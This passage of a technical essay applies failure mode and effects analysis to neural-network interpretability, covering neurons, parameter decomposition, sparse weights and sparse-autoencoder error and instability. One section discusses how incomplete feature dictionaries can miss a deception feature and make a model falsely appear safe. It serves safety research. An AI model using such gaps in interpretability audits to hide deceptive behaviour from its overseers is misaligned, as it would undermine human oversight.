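In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an analyst could describe the effect of a misfire without a separate vocabulary for each layer. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts. In the companion *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can help auditors find hidden behaviours.

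This approach makes the effect columns of a worksheet easier to complete than the function column. An analyst can write that the neuron promotes "John" and that a false activation will make "John" more likely. But to say which activations are false, the analyst also needs to know when the neuron should promote the name. "Whenever the next word should be John" would be a requirement on the whole model, and no single neuron has enough information to satisfy it.

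### How many neurons a prediction needs

Goodfire's pruning result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, they measured how many of the most active neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In every family of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose, from about 14,000 to 286,000.

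| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers don't necessarily contradict circuits of 200 neurons, because the two tests measure different things. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine which of two verb forms the model predicts, whereas the loss depends on the model's entire prediction for every token. Ranking neurons by activation may also keep some that are highly active but have little effect. Larger models start from a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase for them, which makes the test somewhat stricter.

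The results are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job, since a model with more specialised neurons might well use more of them at once. But using so many neurons at once makes failures harder to trace, because the analyst fills in each worksheet row assuming that everything else works as designed. In the largest Gemma model, everything else includes hundreds of thousands of neurons that matter for the same token.

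inneratom-ai also qualified the original result. The 92.2% figure leaves out a shared expert that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had not pruned. Their rule kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, although ranking them all together reduced this to 12%.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of the router. Neurons in the experts responded to few distinct tokens, but only when the group measured them on the tokens that the router had sent. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. The group had not repeated this check on the Goodfire model and warned that the result might not carry over. If it does, a neuron's description is reliable only while the router works normally. A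 routing error could send many neurons tokens that their descriptions do not cover. This would be a common-cause failure, so the router would need its own row in the FMEA table.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what the auditor regards as one thing. For example, one neuron's strong activations are about Donald Trump, while its weak ones include MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Tigges and colleagues also accept that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. They avoid part of the problem by grouping activations by their role in the computation. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that each neuron has several distinct meanings, and uses a system of AI agents to separate and describe them.

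For FMEA, the number of jobs a neuron has matters less than how precisely an analyst can describe them. "People and things connected with Trump" is one job, but it is so broad that it is hard to say when the neuron has failed. A neuron with two narrow jobs would give two good rows in the FMEA table. A high percentage of neurons with one job could therefore come from broad descriptions as well as from neurons that each have a single narrow job.

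The choice of text can also affect the results. Shone and Dunlap mention 2021 research in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour in new situations, and asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. testingthewaters proposes harder material, such as patterns the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The post contains no results, so it does not show that the descriptions would fail. But a safety analyst would care most about these inputs, and a description that holds only for ordinary text would define normal operation without covering the conditions in which failures are likely.

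Three other researchers quoted in the news report on Cammarata's essay thought the claims went too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the work little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

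If combinations of neurons matter a great deal, a list of individual neurons would be complete but would divide the network into the wrong units. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that neither neurons nor ordinary learned features explain a model's activity both accurately and consistently, and proposes a different learned unit. Researchers have also used two other approaches to look for better units in the weights.

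### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that only a few are needed for any one input. The method also works on the weights of attention heads, which have no neurons.

A tiny layer is enough to show the idea. It takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs 2*x* + *y* and *x* + 2*y*. One way to split it is by sum and difference:

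- Piece A reads *x* + *y* and adds 1.5 times that sum to both outputs.
- Piece B reads *x* − *y*, adds half of it to the first output and subtracts half of it from the second.

Pieces A and B together reproduce the layer exactly. B contributes nothing when the two inputs are equal, and A contributes nothing when they are opposite. But the layer can also be split into pieces C and D. C reads only *x* and adds 2*x* to the first output and *x* to the second, while D reads only *y* and adds *y* to the first and 2*y* to the second. When one of the inputs is zero, the second split needs only one piece, while the first needs both.

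The better split therefore depends on which inputs are common, so the pieces depend on the data even though the weights are the same for every analyst.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey described a practical version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Each piece *c* reads one direction **p**꜀ from its input and writes along one direction **q**꜀, so a layer with weights *W* becomes

*W***x** = Σ꜀ (**p**꜀ · **x**) **q**꜀

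For every input, a small helper network estimates how important each piece is, as a number *t*꜀ between 0 and 1. The program then multiplies the piece by a strength

*m*꜀ = *t*꜀ + (1 − *t*꜀) *r*꜀

where *r*꜀ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 runs at a random strength, anywhere from fully off to fully on. Training requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that the output stays almost the same despite the random strengths, and that the importances are as low as possible.

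An engineer might see the second requirement as a test of partial failures. If the output stays the same while hundreds of supposedly unimportant pieces vary at random, those pieces probably do not matter for that input, separately or together. Ordinary ablation usually sets a unit to one fixed value, so it can miss an effect that appears only at other values.

Decomposition does not change the network, so it does not reduce the network's capability. Its drawback is the computation it requires, and it has so far been applied only to small models. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment log shared by Goodfire, uses a language model with 67 million weights, about 500 times smaller than the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Linsefors notes that VPD, one recent version of the method, found fewer active pieces in the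 MLPs than there were neurons, which fits the view that MLPs do not hold many more mechanisms than neurons.

The pieces may still be too small to serve as components, because one mechanism can involve several weight matrices. Researchers therefore group the pieces into mechanisms, and the result depends on the rule they choose. Mayner predicted that a rule based on how pieces affect the output would best recover the known mechanisms of a small test network, but a simpler rule, based on which pieces were important at the same time, did better. Unlike the test network, a language model has no published answer to check the groups against, so two analysts could start from identical pieces and list different components.

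### Training with most weights at zero

Another option is to train a network that is easier to separate into components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. With only a few connections, each neuron has less opportunity to take part in unrelated computations.

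The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each task with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two important neurons and one attention head, and an analyst could write most of its worksheet straight from the wiring:

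| Component | Function | Failure mode | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector neuron | Activate on any quotation mark | Silent on the opening mark | Attention head cannot find the mark |
| Quote type neuron | Positive for a double mark, negative for a single one | Wrong sign | Model closes the string with the wrong mark |
| Attention head | Carry the type of the opening mark to the end of the string | Attends to another token | Model has no reliable information about which mark to use |

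Each function is precise enough to show when the component has failed, because Python determines the right answer. Attention also has its own row here, whereas an ordinary attribution graph takes the attention pattern as given.

The researchers also predicted a failure from the design of another circuit, as engineers do with FMEA. This circuit helped the model close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list was nested. An attention head computed the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the earlier tokens. This average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would get the nesting wrong in long lists, and it did.

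Kurd and Kelly wanted networks in which every parameter has a meaningful description, and these circuits come closer to that than anything in an ordinary language model. But the researchers estimated that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

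They also tried to explain existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The early results were encouraging, but an analyst who used this method would again be listing the parts of a second network, and would have to show that they correspond to parts of the ordinary one.

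## How much of the network the component list leaves out

A list of neurons covers a network's MLP layers exactly, but a dictionary of learned features only approximates the network's activations. An analyst who lists features as components therefore has to find out how much of the activations the features miss.

### Measuring the missing part

For any token, the activations **x** are the sum of the dictionary's reconstruction **x̂** and an error **e**:

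**x** = **x̂** + **e**

One common measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the error's average squared size with how much the activations vary:

FVU = E[‖**x** − **x̂**‖²] / E[‖**x** − **x̄**‖²]

Here **x̄** is the average activation, and E is an average over many tokens. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0%, and one that always outputs **x̄** has an FVU of 100%.

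Another measure, loss recovered, shows how much the error disturbs the model's predictions. Researchers replace **x** with **x̂**, let the later layers run, and measure the loss *L*ᵣ. They compare it with the model's normal loss *L* and with the loss *L*₀ when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

If *L* is 2.0, *L*ᵣ is 2.2 and *L*₀ is 12.0, the dictionary has recovered 9.8 / 10, or 98%.

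Both measures are averages, so they can hide a rare but important omission. Suppose a medical assistant has learned a direction that is active when a message mentions a dangerous combination of drugs, and later layers need this direction to produce a warning. The direction is active on one token in 100 million, with a squared size of 25, and the activations have a total variance of 100. A dictionary without a feature for this direction has an extra squared error of 25 on that one token, which raises its FVU by 2.5 parts in a billion. If losing the direction adds 4 to the loss on that token, loss recovered falls by 4 parts in a billion. Both changes are too small to notice, but in a service that processes 10 billion tokens a day, the model would need the direction 100 times a day.

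Omissions like this are likely because training minimises the same kind of average. When a dictionary has limited room, a feature for a common concept lowers that average more than a feature for a rare danger.

### Dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Two measures of the same reconstruction error can differ widely, as they did for the 16-million-feature dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained in 2024. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. This is a substantial loss of ability, though it does not mean that the dictionary missed 90% of what GPT-4 had learned, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered. Gao and colleagues explain that even a very poor reconstruction scores well on this measure because it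 is compared with setting the residual stream to zero, which damages a model severely.

Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but the results fitted a curve with a floor much better than one that fell towards zero. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, the floor depends on the number *k* of features active at once:

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

With 64 active features, this gives an FVU of about 19%, however many features the dictionary contains. The floor is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues were unsure of its cause. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise.

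Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They looked for the matrix *B* that best predicts the error from the activations, which splits the error into two parts:

**e** = *B***x** + **n**

The predictable part *B***x** typically made up about half of the error, but ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. This part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the remainder **n** stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features did. Engels and colleagues concluded that **n** is probably not a sum of undiscovered features. When they trained new dictionaries on each part, the one for **n** left 59% of the variance unexplained, slightly more than the 54% for *B***x**.

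Adding **n** back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as the size of **n** would suggest, so the model apparently uses it, and an analyst can't safely leave it out as noise. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so an analyst who switched to a larger dictionary would find many of the gaps in the same places.

Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries by checking whether particular concepts had features. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase that mentioned it, generated labels for the five most active features, and asked a person whether any label singled out the concept. Sonnet could name every London borough and tens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

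Some of the missing boroughs may have had a feature outside the top five. The dictionary may also represent a borough by a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together would identify New York City. The borough result therefore shows that concepts lack their own rows, but the reconstruction may still contain the information.

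Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended closely on how common the concept was. The chance of inclusion passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. Sonnet's largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the drug direction in the example above would need a dictionary roughly eight times as large. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. With their methods, finding them all would have taken much more computation than training Sonnet did.

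### Current dictionaries

Loss recovered is now close to its maximum. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports scores of 0.991 to 0.993 for dictionaries of 65,536 features on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Scores this high barely distinguish a well-trained dictionary from a poorly trained one. In one comparison, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.995 for a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens and 0.997 for one trained on 500 million. Both used at least 1,700 features per token, far more than usual, which makes a high score easier to reach.

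FVU can be just as misleading. In many models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous activations that put most of the variance along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries for this model that had an overall FVU of only 0.04% because they reproduced that direction almost perfectly, even though they missed 33% of the variance in all other directions.

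The same work measures the error in published dictionaries on Wikipedia text. The table below covers one middle-layer dictionary for each of four models.

| Model | Year of dictionary | Features | Active per token | FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 65,536 | 60 | 11% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 2026 | 65,536 | 100 | 15% | 1,574% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extreme tokens | 2026 | 65,536 | 100 | 28% | 28% |
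| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 131,072 | 58 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 131,072 | 35 | 32% | 32% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and the numbers of active features differ. But on ordinary tokens, even the recent dictionaries miss about a quarter of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The Qwen3-8B dictionary comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries for every layer of seven models. *Qwen-Scope* left extremely large activations out of the training data to keep training stable. When the test includes tokens with these activations, which are only 0.8% of the total, the error outside the dominant direction is almost 16 times the variance, which is far worse than always guessing the average.

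These tokens are important. Deleting the dominant direction from a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B raised its loss from 2.6 to 8.4. An analyst could exclude the tokens from an FMEA with a stated reason, as the Department of Defense allows for components, but it would be better to give the direction its own row in the analysis. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a suitable training method, in which researchers remove the direction before training the dictionary and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

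Coverage also depends on which part of a layer the dictionary describes. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for Qwen3-4B explained notably less of the variance in the outputs of middle-layer MLPs than in the residual stream. The transcoders used to build attribution graphs have to predict MLP outputs.

### Ruling out a kind of feature

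An engineer with a complete parts list can say that a machine contains no mercury switch. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 that researchers could one day make similar statements about neural networks by listing all their features, and Chris Olah, one of the group, returned to the idea in later essays. Applied to deception, the argument would run like this:

1. The model deceives users only when a feature for deception is active.
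2. The list contains every feature in the model.
3. No feature on the list is a feature for deception.
4. Therefore, the model does not deceive users.

With a partial list, premise 2 is false, and the analyst can conclude only that none of the listed features is for deception. An analyst who treated such a list as complete and found no feature for a London borough would conclude that Sonnet had never learned about that borough, even though Sonnet could name it.

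Premise 1 is also doubtful. If the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can together identify New York City without a separate feature for it, several harmless-looking features might together produce deception. A complete list of features would not solve this problem, because the analyst would also have to check their combinations.

Barez and colleagues warned in November 2026 against declaring a model safe after a partial search of its features. In their example, a safety team fine-tunes a model and then checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contributes to deception and declares the model safer. But a feature with a harmless description, which the team would not have checked, could still influence deceptive behaviour.

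They also question whether a mechanism's absence from a dictionary or transcoder shows that the model lacks it. Two networks can give the same output through different computations, so the original model may contain a mechanism that its substitute lacks. A low reconstruction error does not remove this doubt, because it shows only that the activations match.

A partial list of components can still help an analyst find failures, such as the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku's known-answer features. The list needs to cover the whole network only if the analyst wants to claim that nothing else can go wrong.

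### Accounting for the error

The simplest remedy is to give the reconstruction error its own row in the worksheet, as attribution graphs do with error nodes. The listed items then add up exactly to the layer's activations. Templeton and colleagues similarly kept the error when they clamped Sonnet's features, changing one feature in the reconstruction and adding the original error back. This lets an analyst trace a feature's failure through the real network without losing the part the features don't capture. The analyst can also delete the error on many prompts and record how often the answer changes, which gives a rough idea of the error's importance.

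However, the function column in the error's row would be blank. An analyst can treat a sealed electronics unit as one component because it has a specified job, but the error is whatever a particular dictionary missed, so nobody can say when it has failed. The detection column would be easier to fill in, because a program can calculate the error on every token and flag unusually large values. In the drug example, with an FVU of 20%, the squared error might rise from about 20 to 45 on the crucial token. A threshold could catch that, but it might also flag many harmless tokens.

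Another remedy is to prove a limit on how much the error matters. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive one for the average loss. Let *R* be the model's average loss on new text, in bits per token. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, they show that

*R* ≤ *R*ₛ + *g* + *D* × *q*

*R*ₛ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and *g* is the average difference between that loss and the model's normal loss. The last term covers new passages that need features absent from an earlier calibration sample, where *q* is the share of such passages and *D* the largest possible difference in loss. For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the terms add up to about 7.2 bits:

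6.21 + 0.92 + 16.97 × 0.0029 ≈ 7.2

The sampling allowance raises the limit to 7.9 bits. That is still informative, because guessing every token with equal probability would give 17 bits, but the model's measured loss is only 5.3 bits. Researchers could get a tighter limit by testing the model directly. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use the dictionary instead, to find out whether it preserves enough information to support a limit at all.

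At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the limit would be worse than guessing even with unlimited test data. With the layer 4 reconstruction in place, the model's most likely next token matched the original's less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. The early reconstructions were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features per token in every dictionary, regardless of the rule it had used in training. This may have made some reconstructions worse.

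The missing drug direction barely affects average loss, so we would learn almost nothing about it from even a tight limit on that average. A safety claim would need a limit that holds on every input, like El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's limit for crashed neurons. Early errors grew so much in Llama that such a limit would probably be too loose to use.

A more modest option is to report how much of the network the analysis covered. Barez and colleagues recommend stating results precisely, for example that the analysts found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. This helps others challenge the result, as a list of omitted components does in an ordinary FMEA. But analysts of a neural network can report only how much they left out, whereas an engineer who omits the mounting brackets can name them and explain why they don't matter. Even the amount left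 out depends on the measure. GPT-4's dictionary looks nearly complete by loss recovered but far from complete by equivalent computing power.

The fraction of a model examined is not the probability that the model is safe. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations. If the model had one deception circuit, equally likely to be anywhere, the analysis would have a 70% chance of missing it. The real chance could be higher, because dictionaries tend to miss rare features, and dangerous behaviour may be rare.

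Even a dictionary with no error would not give the analyst a complete list of failure modes. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly with one active feature per token by having a separate feature for every possible state of the layer. That list would leave nothing out, but the analyst could describe each feature's function only as being active when the layer is in one exact state. The worksheet would still not show which states lead to a wrong answer.

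## Whether a second analysis would find the same components

Any two analysts would list the same neurons for a network, but they might list different learned features, because the dictionary those features come from is trained from random starting weights.

### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. When two autoencoders each learned 131,000 features from one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other.

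A dictionary's features have no fixed order, so the researchers had to pair them up before comparing them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm gave each feature in the first dictionary its own partner in the second, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. The researchers ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees, is a strong resemblance because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

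About 39,000 of the 131,072 features recur and 92,000 do not. If two analysts each gave every feature a row, their worksheets would have about 39,000 rows in common, and about 184,000 rows would appear in only one worksheet.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduces the share of features found in just one of them. For Pythia-160M, a small model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others. A curve that levels off above zero fit this trend better than one that falls to zero.

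Many of the unmatched features seem interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a detection test. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary responds to groups of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two is only 0.10. An analyst using the second dictionary would have no reason to suspect that the analysis was missing a row about court citations.

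Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, so an FMEA analyst who enlarges the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error makes it less likely that a colleague will find the same features.

### Why TopK dictionaries varied more

TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, depended more on the seed than ReLU dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, even when both used about the same number of active features. Paulo and Belrose did not establish why, but the training objectives may explain it. Suppose some activations fill a wedge in a plane, and the dictionary may use two features to reproduce them. Any two directions that enclose the wedge can do this perfectly. TopK limits only the number of active features, so all these pairs meet its objective equally well, and which one it learns depends on the random start. A sparsity penalty increases with total activation,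 which is lowest when the two directions lie exactly along the edges of the wedge.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also blame the hard limit on active features. They trained several types of dictionary, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

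| Type of dictionary | Average active features | Variance unexplained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 16.7% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 11.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several limits at once) | 64 | 12.4% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is by far the most repeatable, so an analyst who chooses it is more likely to find the same components in a second analysis. It also has the largest error, so those components leave more of the network unaccounted for.

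Studies differ on this ranking. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that TopK dictionaries were more consistent than standard ReLU ones. Paulo and Belrose have suggested that dead features may explain part of the disagreement, according to Brzozowski and Chung (2026) in *Ablating Archetypes*. This is plausible because a feature that never activates has little chance to move from its random starting direction towards a shared one. The result may therefore depend on how well each group trained its dictionaries.

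### What the unstable features contain

In their main experiment, which compared 96 TopK dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues found most of the useful signal in the stable features. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%), so for a fair comparison the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

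The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features but in only 11.3% of the labels for stable features. The labels for stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings.

Checking whether a feature recurs can also catch an error that checking its label would miss. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many features still received labels with high scores, but very few were stable. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, likewise warn that high label scores do not guarantee that a dictionary has recovered anything the model computes with.

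The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. A subspace is everything that can be made by combining a given set of directions. For example, two directions in a plane can be combined to reach any point in it. Many different pairs of directions describe the same plane, and each dictionary may contain a different pair.

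The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they occupied a similar region in each run. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produced all the unstable features in GPT-2.

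With more training, the unstable share fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

### Training dictionaries to agree

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, trace part of the instability to the fact that ordinary training does not fully constrain how each feature's encoder weights **e**ᵢ relate to its decoder direction **d**ᵢ. If the network's activations consist of exactly one unit of the feature, the encoder should output 1, so **e**ᵢ · **d**ᵢ should equal 1 (ignoring the constants). In ordinary dictionaries, this product is close to 1 for many features but near 0 for a substantial group.

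Aligned training makes the value 1 for every feature. It starts from a freely adjustable list of weights **z**ᵢ and corrects it:

**e**ᵢ = **z**ᵢ + **d**ᵢ (1 − **z**ᵢ · **d**ᵢ) / ‖**d**ᵢ‖²

For example, if **d** is (2, 0) and **z** is (0.2, 0.5), their dot product is 0.4. The correction adds 0.15 times **d** to **z**, which gives **e** = (0.5, 0.5), and **e** · **d** is then 1.

In Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained this way from different seeds were more similar to each other throughout training than ordinary ones were. They also had smaller errors and almost no dead features. Brzozowski and Chung tested only this model and Pythia-160M. They report the average similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary rather than the share of features that recur, so it is hard to say how much the method would raise a figure like 30%.

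Brzozowski and Chung criticise a rival solution, the archetypal dictionaries that Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each feature's direction in these dictionaries must be a mixture of typical activations, which a clustering program finds beforehand. Fel and colleagues reported that separate runs agreed well, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that all the runs began with the same cluster centres as their directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When they started each run randomly instead, the average distance between archetypal dictionaries fell only to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK dictionaries. An ordinary dictionary that started from the shared cluster centres was also more repeatable than the archetypal one.

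Analysts could still agree on a starting point or all use one published dictionary, as engineers share a parts catalogue, so that reviewers would at least be discussing the same rows. But this agreement would not be evidence that the rows correspond to anything in the network, and the identity condition requires analysts to work independently.

Song and colleagues want researchers to treat consistency as an essential standard for judging dictionaries, alongside reconstruction error. One practical benefit is that researchers could reuse labels they had already checked. They measure consistency as the average similarity of matched features, and TopK dictionaries for a language model scored about 0.80. Many rows could still be missing at that score. If 70% of the features matched at 0.97 and the other 30% at 0.40, the average would also be about 0.80.

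They also give conditions under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most *k* features, no two such sums may coincide, and the data must cover enough combinations. For a dictionary of *m* features, their theorem uses this many examples:

*n* = *k* × C(*m*, *k*)²

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *m*. With 16 features and three active at once, this is already 3 × 560², or 940,800. The theorem gives a sufficient number, and in practice far fewer can do, since in an artificial test of this size TopK dictionaries came very close to the true features with only 50,000 examples. The harder condition for a language model is exactness, because real dictionaries leave a substantial error.

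### A stable subset or a subspace as the component

An analyst could list only the features that keep reappearing across dictionaries. To build something close to such a list, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most repeatable features and trained the result briefly. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Among lists of learned features, this is probably the one a second analyst is most likely to reproduce.

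The second analyst would have to use the same method, though, including the same dictionary size. The selection also favours features that are active often. The evidence that the other features matter little is an average over ordinary text, which can hide a rare but important feature. With further training, some features in the pooled dictionary moved towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruct something.

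A subspace is easier to reproduce but harder to use as a component. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively filled between 450 and 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, or about 60%. A worksheet could give this region one row, but nobody could state its function. It would also have more failure modes, because a point in a subspace can be wrong in any direction, not just too high or too low. A small subspace with a clear meaning, such as a plane for the time of day, would be easier to use, but researchers would first have to divide the large region into pieces like this.

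### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary changes its features in ways beyond the effect of the seed. In feature splitting, one broad feature becomes several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l", where a single "starts with L" feature might have been enough. Such a split need not be a problem for an analyst, who can describe both features and see how they are related.

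Absorption is more troublesome. Another dictionary for the same model had a feature for words that start with "S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but the ablation had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

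The sparsity penalty encourages the dictionary to merge features that occur together. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" needs one unit of each. Two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single feature along it incurs a penalty of only about 1.41 and reproduces the same activations. Since "short" always starts with "S", merging them loses nothing.

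Absorption would produce two wrong rows in an FMEA. The analyst would record a "stays silent" failure for the "starts with S" feature, although the model still spells the word correctly. The row for the "short" feature would omit an effect of its failure, because its label doesn't mention spelling.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Absorption may help explain why Tian and colleagues found larger dictionaries less sensitive. It is probably not the main cause of disagreement between seeds, since dictionaries with fewer active features have more absorption, yet Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed more.

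### Dictionary size and indenture level

Choosing a dictionary size looks a little like choosing an indenture level, except that indenture levels nest. Each bearing belongs to one reaction wheel assembly, so an engineer can trace the effects of a bearing's failure up to the assembly and then to the spacecraft.

Smaller dictionaries are only partly nested within larger ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features. It tests whether any size yields canonical units, defined as unique, complete and indivisible.

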